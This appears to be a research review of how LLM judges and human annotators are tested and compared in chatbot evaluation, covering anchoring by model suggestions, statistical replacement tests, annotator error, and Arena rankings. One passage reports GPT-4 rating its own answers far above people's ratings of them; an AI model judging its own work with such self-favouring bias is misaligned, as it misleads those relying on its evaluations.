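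*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found in a controlled experiment that suggestions from a language model can greatly change human labels. The 410 annotators matched quotes from community conversations to themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Some worked without suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, either as text beside the quote or already highlighted in the form. Five people judged each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

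People chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned to the main set of quotes when they worked without its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. This changed what the conversations appeared to contain. People who worked without suggestions found four quotes in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data, while those who saw suggestions found 19.

The researchers then tested the models against the human labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses a label or adds a wrong one.

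| Model | F1 against people who worked alone | F1 against people who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both tests, so the entire gain came from changes in the human labels. Some of these changes may have been corrections, because annotators working alone can overlook a theme. But agreement with labels that people revised after seeing a model's answers does not measure how well the model matches their independent judgment.

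Ordinary quality checks did not reveal the influence. Annotators failed 11.6% of the comprehension questions, with no significant difference between the groups. People who saw suggestions took no less time, although they spent part of it answering an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. They generally reported more confidence in their work.

Highlighting GPT-4's labels in the form also makes agreement between people misleading. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without highlighting, but 38% with it. A researcher could mistake this increase for a sign of a clearer task or more careful annotators. Leave-one-out agreement has the same problem, since the held-out person and the majority have seen the same suggestion.

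Labeling themes differs from comparing chatbot answers. The five annotators often had to choose among many possible labels, and their agreement was low to moderate even before they saw suggestions, so suggestions could easily influence their choices. A suggestion may have less effect when one of two chatbot answers is plainly better, but it could have just as much effect on close comparisons, where MT-Bench's annotators were probably least sure of their votes.

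Researchers who want to test a judge and also use it to help annotators can first save the annotators' independent votes. They can then show each annotator an argument for one of the two answers, picked at random, and record any change in the vote. If annotators switch toward the judge's choice about as often as away from it, the arguments are merely persuasive. If they switch mainly toward it, the judge's choice may reflect something they missed. In either case, the judge's agreement score should come from the votes saved before anyone saw an argument.

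## Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

If an LLM judge agrees with people on 68 of 100 comparisons, that score alone can't justify using it in place of people. Sampling error could put the true rate anywhere from 59% to 77%, and without a reliable estimate of how often people agree with each other, a researcher can't tell whether 68% is close to human agreement or well below it. Even if both rates were known, the researcher would still have to decide how much agreement to give up for a judge that costs far less than a person.

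Before running a statistical test, the researcher states a question, such as whether the judge agrees with people about as well as another person would. They also set a margin, which is the largest shortfall they would accept, and an error rate, usually 5%, which limits how often a judge that falls short by more than the margin will pass. The judge passes only if there is enough evidence that its shortfall is within the margin, so a good judge can fail in a small study.

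### Holding out each annotator in turn

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with each annotator separately. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. Applied to comparisons, the test works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each comparison, find the share of the remaining annotators that the judge matches and the share that the absent annotator matches.
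2. Count how often the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Draws count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is higher than the annotator's rate minus the margin.
4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin is 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts, because replacing more expensive people saves more money. Suppose that on 100 comparisons the judge does better on 20, the annotator does better on 25, and they draw on 55. Counting draws for both, their rates are 75% and 80%. Before the correction for repeated tests, the judge wins if the researcher classes the annotator as an expert, but loses if the researcher classes the same annotator as a crowd worker.

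Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was a set of 120 comparisons from MT-Bench, judged by three experts. GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. But with a basic prompt, GPT-4o beat none of the three experts, even with the 20-point margin.

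This failure is weak evidence that GPT-4o was worse than the experts. Each expert had judged only about 82 comparisons. Most comparisons had two votes, so the "remaining annotators" were usually one person. The published figures imply that the expert did better than GPT-4o on about 23% of comparisons. If GPT-4o also did better on 23%, sampling error alone could move the difference by 15 points either way. A judge exactly as good as the experts would probably pass but could easily fail.

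A researcher could also help a judge pass by comparing it with careless annotators. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree and, if agreement is low, to use a margin below 10 points and more items.

### Comparing human and mixed panels

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, propose a "Statistical Turing Test" of whether a model can join a group of annotators without changing how well the group agrees. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, for a human panel. They then replace each annotator's labels in turn with the model's and average the alphas of the resulting mixed panels. The model passes if this average is equivalent to the human panel's alpha, meaning that the two differ by no more than a set margin. The margin is a chosen fraction of the difference in alpha between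 two separate human panels.

GPT-4o mini was tested on two datasets, neither of which compares chatbots. On movie ratings, alpha was 0.199 with or without the model, and the model passed (p = 0.004). On judgments of whether political statements about COVID-19 were true, alpha was 0.098 without the model and 0.100 with it, but the model failed (p = 0.155).

He et al. attribute the failure to the difficulty of fact-checking, but average agreement rose slightly when the model was added. The margin is a more likely cause, because it varied widely across runs (mean 0.034, standard deviation 0.030) and shrinks to almost nothing whenever two human panels happen to agree equally well. The test also had little power to identify a bad judge, because one annotator among 43 barely affects alpha. Even random labels lowered alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090.

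Another problem with the p-values is that their formula counts repeated draws from the same data as new evidence. The researchers make these draws, each a random set of items, to estimate sampling error, and running more of them can lower the p-value without any new votes.

A judge also fails an equivalence test if it raises agreement too much. This makes sense if the judge is meant to imitate human variation, but a researcher who wants a more reliable annotator would welcome the increase.

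### AltRA-Test, step by step

Both of these tests need the same people to label many of the same items. Large preference datasets rarely meet this condition, since many people may each contribute only a few votes. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, designed a test that needs several votes per item but does not use the annotators' identities. For chatbot comparisons, it has these steps:

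1. Draw a random sample of comparisons, as large as the original set, allowing repeats.
2. For each one, draw k of its human votes (normally three). These form the human panel.
3. Replace one of the k votes, chosen at random, with the judge's vote to form the mixed panel.
4. Calculate alpha for each panel across the whole sample. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin.
5. Repeat the process 300 times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds.

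The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

R_h is the human panel's alpha, so 1 − R_h is its level of disagreement. The constant c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the researcher will accept, and k_c is the panel size for which they chose c. Omar and colleagues recommend c = 0.1 with panels of three.

Suppose human agreement is 0.42, the level in the Guanaco study. If c = 0.1 and k = k_c, the margin is 0.1 × 1 × 0.58 = 0.058, so alpha may fall to 0.362.

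The judge's own agreement with people can be lower than 0.362. In a panel of three, the judge belongs to only two of the three pairs, so the panel's alpha falls by two thirds of the gap between people's alpha with each other and the judge's alpha with them. If the judge uses each option as often as people do, that gap can be 0.058 × 3/2 = 0.087, which puts the judge's alpha with people at about 0.33. With two equally popular options, people would agree with each other 71% of the time and the judge would have to agree with them about 67% of the time. In a panel of ten, the judge belongs to only a fifth of the pairs, so the factor k_c/k reduces the margin to 0.017, which keeps the standard for the judge the same.

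### How often judges pass

Omar and colleagues first simulated labels with known correct answers, so they knew which judges were better than the human annotators. With 200 items and four possible labels, AltRA-Test passed 98% of the better judges and about 1% of the worse ones. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the better judges. With 200 items but only two possible labels, it passed 82% of them, so a study without a tie option needs more comparisons.

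They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, which left 201 judge-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which included an instruction to reason before answering, judges passed in 71 pairs (35%). With each judge's best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%). The higher figure is somewhat generous because each judge had up to five chances to pass, and a lucky result on any of them counted.

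Whether a judge passed depended heavily on the task. With the default prompt, every judge passed when rating restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating how persuasive an argument was. In 49 of the 71 passes, the judge raised the panel's agreement.

Among judges that passed the test with 300 items, the median number needed to pass was 111. One image dataset also had correct answers, so the test's results could be checked against the judges' accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

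The choice of test still affects which judges pass. On nine datasets that suited both methods, AltRA-Test and the Alternative Annotator Test gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset about irony, nine judges passed AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. Nobody can tell which verdicts were right without correct answers to check them against.

### Results on chatbot preferences

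Only one of the 20 datasets, MultiPref, consists of comparisons between chatbot answers. Its annotators recorded how strongly they preferred an answer on a five-point scale, and their alpha was 0.28, which gives a margin of 0.072. These are the results for some of the judges with the default prompt:

| Panel | Alpha |
|---|---|
| People only | 0.28 |
| With Gemini-3.1 Pro | 0.33 |
| With Gemini-3.7 Flash | 0.30 |
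| With Gemini-3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.28 |
| With Qwen3-14B | 0.26 |
| With GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.24 |
| With Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 |

The study's pass counts imply that all three Gemini models passed on MultiPref with at least one prompt. The two GPT-5.6 models probably failed, even though their average loss of 0.04 is smaller than the margin. A judge has to stay within the margin in 95% of the rounds, and sampling error alone typically took up 0.03 to 0.06 of that margin on other datasets.

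These results are more favorable to judges than the MT-Bench result. The difference could have several causes, because the models are two years newer and the test, annotators and answers also differ. MultiPref's annotators agreed with each other less than the MT-Bench experts did, whose Fleiss's kappa was 0.49, and a less consistent panel is easier for a judge to match.

Most of the study's other preference datasets compare images, web pages, speech or video. Human alpha on those datasets was only 0.01 to 0.12, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. When people barely agree, a judge can pass the test even though their votes show almost no shared preference for it to preserve.

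### A margin that grows with disagreement

The margin is most lenient where people disagree most, so a judge can pass despite being much worse than people when human agreement is low. Omar and colleagues argue that some disagreement is natural in subjective tasks, so a fixed margin would be too strict for some datasets or too loose for others. The last column below shows the lowest alpha a judge could have with people and still pass, assuming a very large number of comparisons and a judge that uses each option as often as people do.

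| Alpha between people | Margin | Lowest passing alpha between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.54 |
| 0.42 | 0.058 | 0.33 |
| 0.28 | 0.072 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.08 |
| 0.13 | 0.087 | 0.00 |

When human alpha is 0.13, a judge that votes at random can pass the test. In simulations with 200 items, however, sampling error made the test stricter. A random judge never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human alpha was below 0.05.

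The recommended minimum of 0.2 excludes random judges but not poor ones, since a judge could pass at that level even if its agreement beyond chance were less than half of people's. Researchers working with preference data can choose a smaller c. With c = 0.05, a judge on MultiPref would need an alpha of about 0.23 with people instead of 0.17. Researchers should also report the mixed panel's alpha, which shows whether a judge improved agreement or passed because the margin was wide.

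### Matching the majority but not a minority

A judge can pass the test by choosing the majority's answer every time. Calderon and colleagues prove that such a judge would get the best possible score on their measure. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different views, judges that followed the larger group usually passed, while those that followed a much smaller group rarely did, even when they made fewer random errors than people.

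The researchers found a real example in DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four judges passed when the researchers drew panels from all the raters. When they ran the test separately within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini-3.1 Pro and both GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx raters.

Those failures were narrow, and a judge that has to pass 13 tests has more chances to fail by bad luck. Omar and colleagues also reply that most studies need one label per item, so a judge should preserve the common preference. That is reasonable for predicting which answer most people will choose. It works poorly for estimating how many people prefer a chatbot, because a judge that always picks the majority's choice exaggerates the win rate just as majority labels do.

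Testing each group separately requires knowing who belongs to it, and demographic labels may not capture tastes such as how much detail people want. Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version of their test that needs no group labels and fails judges that raise agreement too much. But this version needs far more data. With 200 items, judges exactly as error-prone as people passed only 36% of the time.

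### Errors shared by people and models

None of the three tests can detect a mistake that people and the judge both make, such as preferring longer answers regardless of content.

In one simulation by Omar and colleagues, each item had a tempting wrong answer. When both people and judges tended to choose it, every judge that made fewer errors than people passed AltRA-Test. When only people tended to choose it, 91% of such judges passed. A judge that avoids a common human mistake can therefore be slightly less likely to pass.

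AltRA-Test passed only 2% of the less accurate judges, both when human annotators alone had the bias and when the judges shared it. The Alternative Annotator Test passed 18% when only the annotators had the bias. Shared errors therefore did not let many inferior judges through AltRA-Test, but a judge that passes may still repeat the annotators' mistake.

### Consistency with professional annotators

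In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can match professionals who follow detailed written rules. They collected 1,500 items for each of seven tasks, such as sorting billing records and finding medical terms in text, and had five professionals label each item. None of the tasks involved comparing chatbot answers.

The study's best system used three model annotators and a fourth model that chose the final label. On a 100-point scale, average agreement was 63.6 among the five professionals and 61.6 when the system was added as a sixth annotator. These averages combine Fleiss's kappa for six tasks with a different score for medical terms.

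The two-point gap understates the difference because the system belongs to only five of the 15 possible pairs among six annotators. On the six tasks measured by kappa, average agreement fell from 60.5 to 59.2, which implies that the system's kappa with the professionals was about 57. On judging whether an image matched a text, the fall from 56 to 50 implies a kappa of only about 38.

Ke and colleagues also counted how often a label had support from at least two people. Professionals' labels did 88.9% of the time and the system's 74.7%. The scoring exaggerates this difference because a professional's own label counted toward the two, so a professional needed only one colleague to agree, while the system needed two people. If 30% of professionals would choose a particular label, a professional who chose it would have enough support 76% of the time, and the system would have enough 47% of the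 time if it chose the same label. The medical task also accounts for nearly half of the overall gap.

The study does not clearly show whether the system could replace a professional. It does not specify how large a loss would be acceptable, and one of its two measures makes the system look better than it is, while the other makes it look worse.

### Judges that abstain when unsure

A judge can replace people on some comparisons rather than all of them. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a judge that votes only when it is confident enough, and the researcher chooses how often those votes should agree with people's.

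The method estimates confidence by prompting the model several times, each time with a few examples of human votes. If these simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. The researchers use about 500 comparisons with human votes to set the confidence threshold. They start with a very strict threshold and loosen it as long as the plausible upper limit on the judge's disagreement with people stays within the target. For example, if the judge disagrees with people on 29 of 250 comparisons, or 11.6%, the true rate could plausibly be nearly 15%, so that threshold just meets a target of 85% agreement.

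To save money, Jung and colleagues start with a cheap model and pass a comparison to a stronger one only if the cheap model's confidence is low. If the strongest model's confidence is also low, the system gives no judgment. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every comparison. With a target of 85% agreement, the combined system judged 63% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the 90% success rate the method guarantees. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the judgments.

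The guarantee assumes that new comparisons resemble those used to set the threshold. When Jung and colleagues tried the method on chatbots not in that set, it still met its targets more than 90% of the time. But the guarantee covers the average over all judged comparisons, so agreement could be lower on a particular subject, such as math.

The system tended to abstain where people were divided. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new votes per comparison and measured the share that went to the more popular answer. That share averaged 90.2% where the system had voted and 81.5% where it had abstained. The 81.5% reflects less agreement than it seems to, because random votes would average 69% with five voters and 75% with three.

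Sending the remaining comparisons to people is therefore only a partial solution, since one vote each will not settle the contested ones. Leaving out all the remaining comparisons can distort the win rate. If the stronger chatbot wins 80% of the comparisons that the system judges and 55% of the other 37%, its overall win rate is 71%, but a researcher who counts only the judged comparisons would report 80%.

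## How annotator error affects chatbot rankings

Random errors make chatbots look more alike than they are, and researchers can make up for this by collecting more votes. Errors that favor one kind of answer can put the wrong chatbot first, and more votes only make that result look more certain.

### From votes to ratings

A win rate depends on the opponents. A chatbot that wins 70% of its comparisons may be excellent, or it may have faced weak competition. Many studies therefore turn votes into ratings that take the opponents into account. On the scale borrowed from chess:

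chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A chatbot's expected win rate against another depends only on the difference between their ratings. It is 50% when the ratings are equal, 64% with a 100-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead.

There are two common ways to calculate the ratings. The Elo method goes through the votes one at a time and updates both chatbots after each:

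new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales each change in rating. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), who introduced the Guanaco chatbots in *QLoRA*, started every chatbot at 1,000 and set K to 32. A chatbot rated 1,100 gains about 12 points if it beats one rated 1,000 and drops about 20 if it loses. The final ratings depend on the order of the votes, so the researchers averaged them over 10,000 random orders.

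The Bradley–Terry method uses all the votes at once and finds the ratings that make those votes most likely. It can also compare chatbots that were never paired with each other. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, the method predicts that A will beat C four times as often as it loses, or 80% of the time. Arena's version counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

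### Random errors

Suppose chatbot A gives the better answer in a share w of comparisons, and annotators vote for the wrong answer in a share e of comparisons, whichever chatbot wrote it. A gets a vote when it is better and the annotator is right, or when it is worse and the annotator is wrong:

observed win rate = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = w(1 − 2e) + e

If all comparisons in AlpacaFarm were equally hard, the agreement between its human annotators would imply an error rate of about 26%. At that rate, a chatbot with a true win rate of 60% would appear to win 54.8% of comparisons.

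| True win rate | Rating lead | Observed with 10% errors | Observed with 26% errors | Rating lead with 26% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 54% | 52.4% | 17 |
| 60% | 70 | 58% | 54.8% | 33 |
| 75% | 191 | 70% | 62% | 85 |
| 90% | 382 | 82% | 69.2% | 141 |

If a fraction e of votes are wrong, the winning chatbot's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and the number of votes needed to detect it is multiplied by about 1 / (1 − 2e)². With 26% errors, a study needs about 4.3 times as many votes. For a true win rate of 60%, that means about 850 votes instead of 195 to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

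Random votes cause less error than reversed votes because half of them are right by chance. If 10% of votes are random, e is 5%. The annotator-quality model from Aczel and colleagues, described earlier, uses the same formula with e = (1 − q) / 2.

If annotators' error rate is below 50% and the same for every chatbot, the better chatbot still has the higher expected win rate. Dubois and colleagues left deliberate random errors out of AlpacaFarm's simulated evaluations, reasoning that uniform noise does not change the ranking. That is true with unlimited votes, but a real study has a limited number and can get the order wrong. If the better chatbot's true win rate is 55% and the study collects 805 votes, the worse chatbot comes out ahead about 0.2% of the time when there are no errors, but about 9% of the time when 26% of votes are wrong.

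Aczel and colleagues' results also suggest that random error seldom changes the winner when there are enough votes. Their model and a model that ignores annotator quality ranked the same item first on every dataset except the image comparisons described earlier.

The formula assumes that one answer in each comparison is better. If people disagree because their tastes differ, 54.8% may be the share who prefer the chatbot, and there is no error to correct.

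### Errors that favor one kind of answer

Errors are often more common in one direction. If annotators miss a share e₁ of A's wins and a share e₂ of B's wins, the formula becomes:

observed win rate = w(1 − e₁) + (1 − w)e₂

Suppose A is better in 55% of comparisons but writes shorter answers. If annotators miss 30% of A's wins and 21% of B's, they are wrong 26% of the time overall, as before. But A's observed win rate is now 48% instead of 52.4%, so B appears to be better. Additional votes bring the result closer to 48%.

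Annotator error may have affected the rankings in AlpacaFarm. Dubois and colleagues had people compare each model's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human votes won 55.1% of its comparisons, and ChatGPT won only 52.9%. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and they think annotators' preference for longer answers likely explains this result. In AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge chose between answers and ChatGPT had no length limit, ChatGPT won 89% of the time and the small model 44%.

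Length is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The published margins of ±1.7 points are about one standard error for 805 votes, so a gap of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance. The length limit was also meant to make ChatGPT's answers about as long as the other models', so it may have removed an advantage without putting ChatGPT at a disadvantage. And the LLM judge that scored ChatGPT at 89% may favor long answers.

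The small model may also have benefited from learning the annotators' tastes, because its training votes came from the same small pool of crowd workers who evaluated it. Two versions trained on simulated votes won only 43% and 50% of human comparisons. Human votes could be better training data in general, which would explain some of that difference. Evaluating the models with a new group of annotators would be a fairer test.

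Researchers can correct for a bias that they can measure. Arena adjusts for style by adding features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = A's strength − B's strength + effect × feature

The model estimates the effect from the votes and separates it from the chatbots' strengths. Arena used this method in May 2026 for votes from a new source, after it had begun turning 10% of its ordinary one-chatbot conversations into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes favored the answer on the left and chatbots from the same organization as the one that had written the earlier replies. Randomizing the order of the answers evens out the first bias but not the second, which helps the organizations whose chatbots people were already using.

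This method corrects only the biases that someone has thought to include. It can also remove real differences in quality, since longer answers are sometimes better. A correction that suits one kind of task may not suit another. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it stopped adjusting the search ranking for style by default while it studied the difference.

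### Why rankings can agree when votes do not

Two judges can disagree on many comparisons and still rank chatbots in the same order. Suppose one chatbot has a true win rate of 70%, and a person and an LLM judge each make independent random errors on 26% of comparisons. They agree on only 62% of comparisons, a kappa of about 0.2. But each judge picks the better chatbot about 60% of the time, so after casting 800 votes, each is almost certain to rank it first.

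Agreement about rankings depends heavily on how much the chatbots differ in quality. If the true win rate is 52%, the two judges still agree on 62% of comparisons. But if they judge separate sets of 800 comparisons, each has only a 71% chance of ranking the better chatbot first, and they choose the same winner 59% of the time.

In AlpacaFarm, the chatbots' win rates against Davinci003, as judged by humans, ranged from 6.5% for an untuned base model to 69.8% for GPT-4, a difference of about 610 rating points. The simulated annotators matched the human majority on only 65% of comparisons, yet the simulated and human rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. (Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0.) Only two pairs of neighboring chatbots swapped places. The correlation was 0.94 among the models the researchers had trained, a group that excluded the strongest and weakest chatbots.

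This comparison tested the whole development process as well as the judges. For most training methods, the models in the simulated ranking were trained on simulated votes, and those in the human ranking on human votes. The high correlation therefore supports using simulated votes to choose a training method, but it is less direct evidence that simulated and human judges would rank the same set of models alike.

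Dettmers and colleagues found much less agreement between people and GPT-4 when both judged the same eight chatbots on 80 prompts. The kappa between GPT-4 and the human majority was 0.25 on individual comparisons, and the correlation between their rankings of the chatbots was only 0.55.

| Chatbot | Rating from people | Rating from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,176 | 1,348 |
| Guanaco-65B | 1,023 | 1,022 |
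| Guanaco-7B | 1,010 | 879 |
| Guanaco-33B | 1,009 | 992 |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 | 974 |
| Guanaco-13B | 975 | 913 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 |
| Bard | 909 | 902 |

People's ratings for seven of the eight chatbots were within 114 points of one another, so small changes in the ratings could change the order. With 80 prompts and seven opponents, sampling error alone would be about 30 points either way. The paper gives margins of only ±1 point for GPT-4's ratings, but these margins seem to reflect the random ordering of the votes and not the small number of prompts.

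Closeness explains only part of the disagreement. The human and GPT-4 ratings in the table have a correlation of 0.62, slightly higher than the published figure, but the correlation rises to 0.96 without Guanaco-7B. This chatbot would win about 52% of comparisons with the other seven according to the human ratings, but only about 34% according to GPT-4's. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance, so GPT-4 and the human annotators seem to have judged Guanaco-7B's answers by different standards.

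GPT-4 also rated its own answers much more highly than people did. Its rating from people implies a 73% win rate against a chatbot rated 1,000, while the rating it gave itself implies 88%. This possible bias did not affect its rank because it was far ahead under both ratings. The same bias could have moved a chatbot in the middle of the table several places if that chatbot had been judging its own answers.

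*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM judges agree less with Arena's human rankings when chatbots have similar scores. Several combinations of judges and prompts produced rankings with a correlation above 0.9 with Arena's, but agreement fell sharply when the paper counted only pairs of chatbots with similar Arena scores. It left out pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped, so the human order was reasonably certain. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model should therefore not rely heavily on a correlation calculated over a wide range of chatbots.

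Gao and colleagues also found that the judges most accurate on individual comparisons do not always produce the best rankings, possibly because bias harms a ranking more than random error does. Suppose chatbot B is better than A in 55% of comparisons. A judge that is right 70% of the time and makes random errors gives B a win rate of 52%, which ranks the two correctly. A judge that is right 80% of the time but always errs in A's favor gives B a win rate of 35%, which wrongly ranks A first.

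### Careless and dishonest votes on Arena

Anyone can vote on Arena, so its ranking has to withstand careless votes. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested whether it does, using about 55,000 of the site's votes on 64 chatbots. They treated the original ranking as correct, replaced some of the votes with random ones, and tracked the ranks of three chatbots.

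| Chatbot | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three chatbots moved five places. Random votes at that rate should shrink the gaps between chatbots by only about a tenth and, on average, leave their order unchanged. Mistral-7B fell, while Llama-2-13B fell and then rose, which suggests that the chatbots were nearly tied with their neighbors. All three ranked well below the top, and together they appeared in less than 10% of the votes. Researchers could check how much of the movement is due to carelessness by resampling the original votes, without adding random ones, and seeing how far the ranks move.

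Dishonest votes are more harmful because they all shift the ranking in the same direction. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of votes with votes for a chosen chatbot, each of the three chatbots they tested rose by at least four places. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that about a thousand votes could change the ranking in an offline copy of Arena. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defenses that, by their analysis, make an attack substantially more expensive.

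Careless votes are hard to remove because they resemble honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and judged five qualities separately, including reasoning and writing style. Even so, their agreement was low, with Fleiss's kappa ranging from −0.12 to 0.27 across the qualities and pairs of chatbots. A filter that removed annotators who disagreed with others would have discarded some of these students' votes.

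Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the overall chatbot ranking implied by each person's votes, since people tend to agree more about chatbots than about single answers. This requires many votes per person, which casual visitors rarely provide. The researchers also argue that votes on evenly matched answers should count, because such votes are evidence that the chatbots are similar.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

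Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which chatbot ranked first. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two chatbots. They then removed the votes that contributed most, recalculated the ratings and checked whether the order had changed. Because they recalculated the ratings, every change they report is real, but the method can miss cases in which removing fewer votes would be enough.

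| Data | Votes or games removed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 | 49,938 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 | 29,845 |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 | 10,501 |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-Bench, LLM judge | 40 | 2,400 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In both votes, it had lost to a chatbot ranked below 40th. Upsets like these have an unusually large effect on a rating because the rating method assigns them such a low probability. A newer language model judged both votes untypical of what users would prefer, but that does not prove that the voters were careless.

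The result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. An election decided by two votes is also fragile, even if everyone voted carefully. The basketball data support this reading, because the games' results contain no annotator error, yet removing 17 of almost 110,000 games changed the top team. Huang and colleagues also found that a pair's ranking was more fragile when the two scores were close.

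MT-Bench's greater stability has been attributed to its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. Large gaps in performance between the chatbots are another likely reason, since MT-Bench had only six and GPT-4 was well ahead of Claude in second place. Researchers could separate these explanations by having experts and ordinary visitors vote on the same pairs of chatbots.

### How Arena handles errors

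Arena has added several filters since these votes were collected. In July 2025, it began discarding votes on very common prompts (about 10% of votes) and votes where the user had tried to find out which chatbot was answering (under 4%). In September 2025, it added a filter for people with statistically unusual voting patterns, meant to catch those who vote arbitrarily. In its announcement, Arena did not report how many votes this filter removes or how often it flags careful voters with unusual tastes.

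In January 2026, Arena applied its filters more consistently and reported minimal changes in the rankings, though scores could change more for models with few votes. The rankings would change little if most of the bad votes were random, but also if the filters missed the bad votes that distorted the rankings.

Arena also now shows how uncertain each rank is. Arena gives each model a "rank spread" based on the confidence intervals around the scores:

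best rank = 1 + number of models whose interval lies entirely above this model's

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's

Suppose the model in third place has a score interval of 1,444 to 1,456. The first-place model's interval is 1,465 to 1,475, the second's is 1,455 to 1,465, and the fourth's is 1,435 to 1,445. The third-place model's interval overlaps with the second's and the fourth's but not the first's, so its rank spread is 2 to 4. The spread accounts for random error but not for a bias shared by most voters, which could shift every interval away from the correct score.

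Random error can also turn into bias if a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized Arena over such private tests. In its reply, Arena estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points when each has 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar result. With 3,000 votes, random error in a rating is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high on average. Arena now marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough new votes.

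Mistakes in the votes can also spread to automated rankings. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank chatbots with reward models trained on millions of its users' choices, according to its *Product Changelog*. Random errors should largely average out in training, but a reward model can learn a preference that most voters share and apply it to chatbots that no person has compared.

### A study budget

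Suppose a researcher compares two chatbots, and the better one has a true win rate of 55%. The study collects one vote per prompt and should have an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% significance level. At AlpacaFarm's rates, each vote costs 30 cents and takes about 43 seconds.

| Share of wrong votes | Observed win rate | Votes | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 783 | 9 | $235 |
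| 10% | 54% | 1,224 | 15 | $367 |
| 26% | 52.4% | 3,404 | 41 | $1,021 |

More accurate annotators are worth a higher price, though higher pay doesn't guarantee fewer errors. One vote with a 10% error rate is worth about 2.8 votes with a 26% error rate, so the researcher could pay up to 83 cents for it and still save money. If each vote cost 50 cents and took 51 seconds, as in MT-Bench, the more accurate study would cost $612 and take 17 hours.

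The researcher also needs to know the error rate in advance. A pilot study with two votes on each of 200 comparisons would cost $120. If the annotators agreed on 62% of them, the best estimate of the error rate would be 26%, but the plausible range would be so wide that the main study could need anywhere from about 2,100 to 8,200 votes. The estimate would also be wrong if much of the disagreement came from differences in taste.

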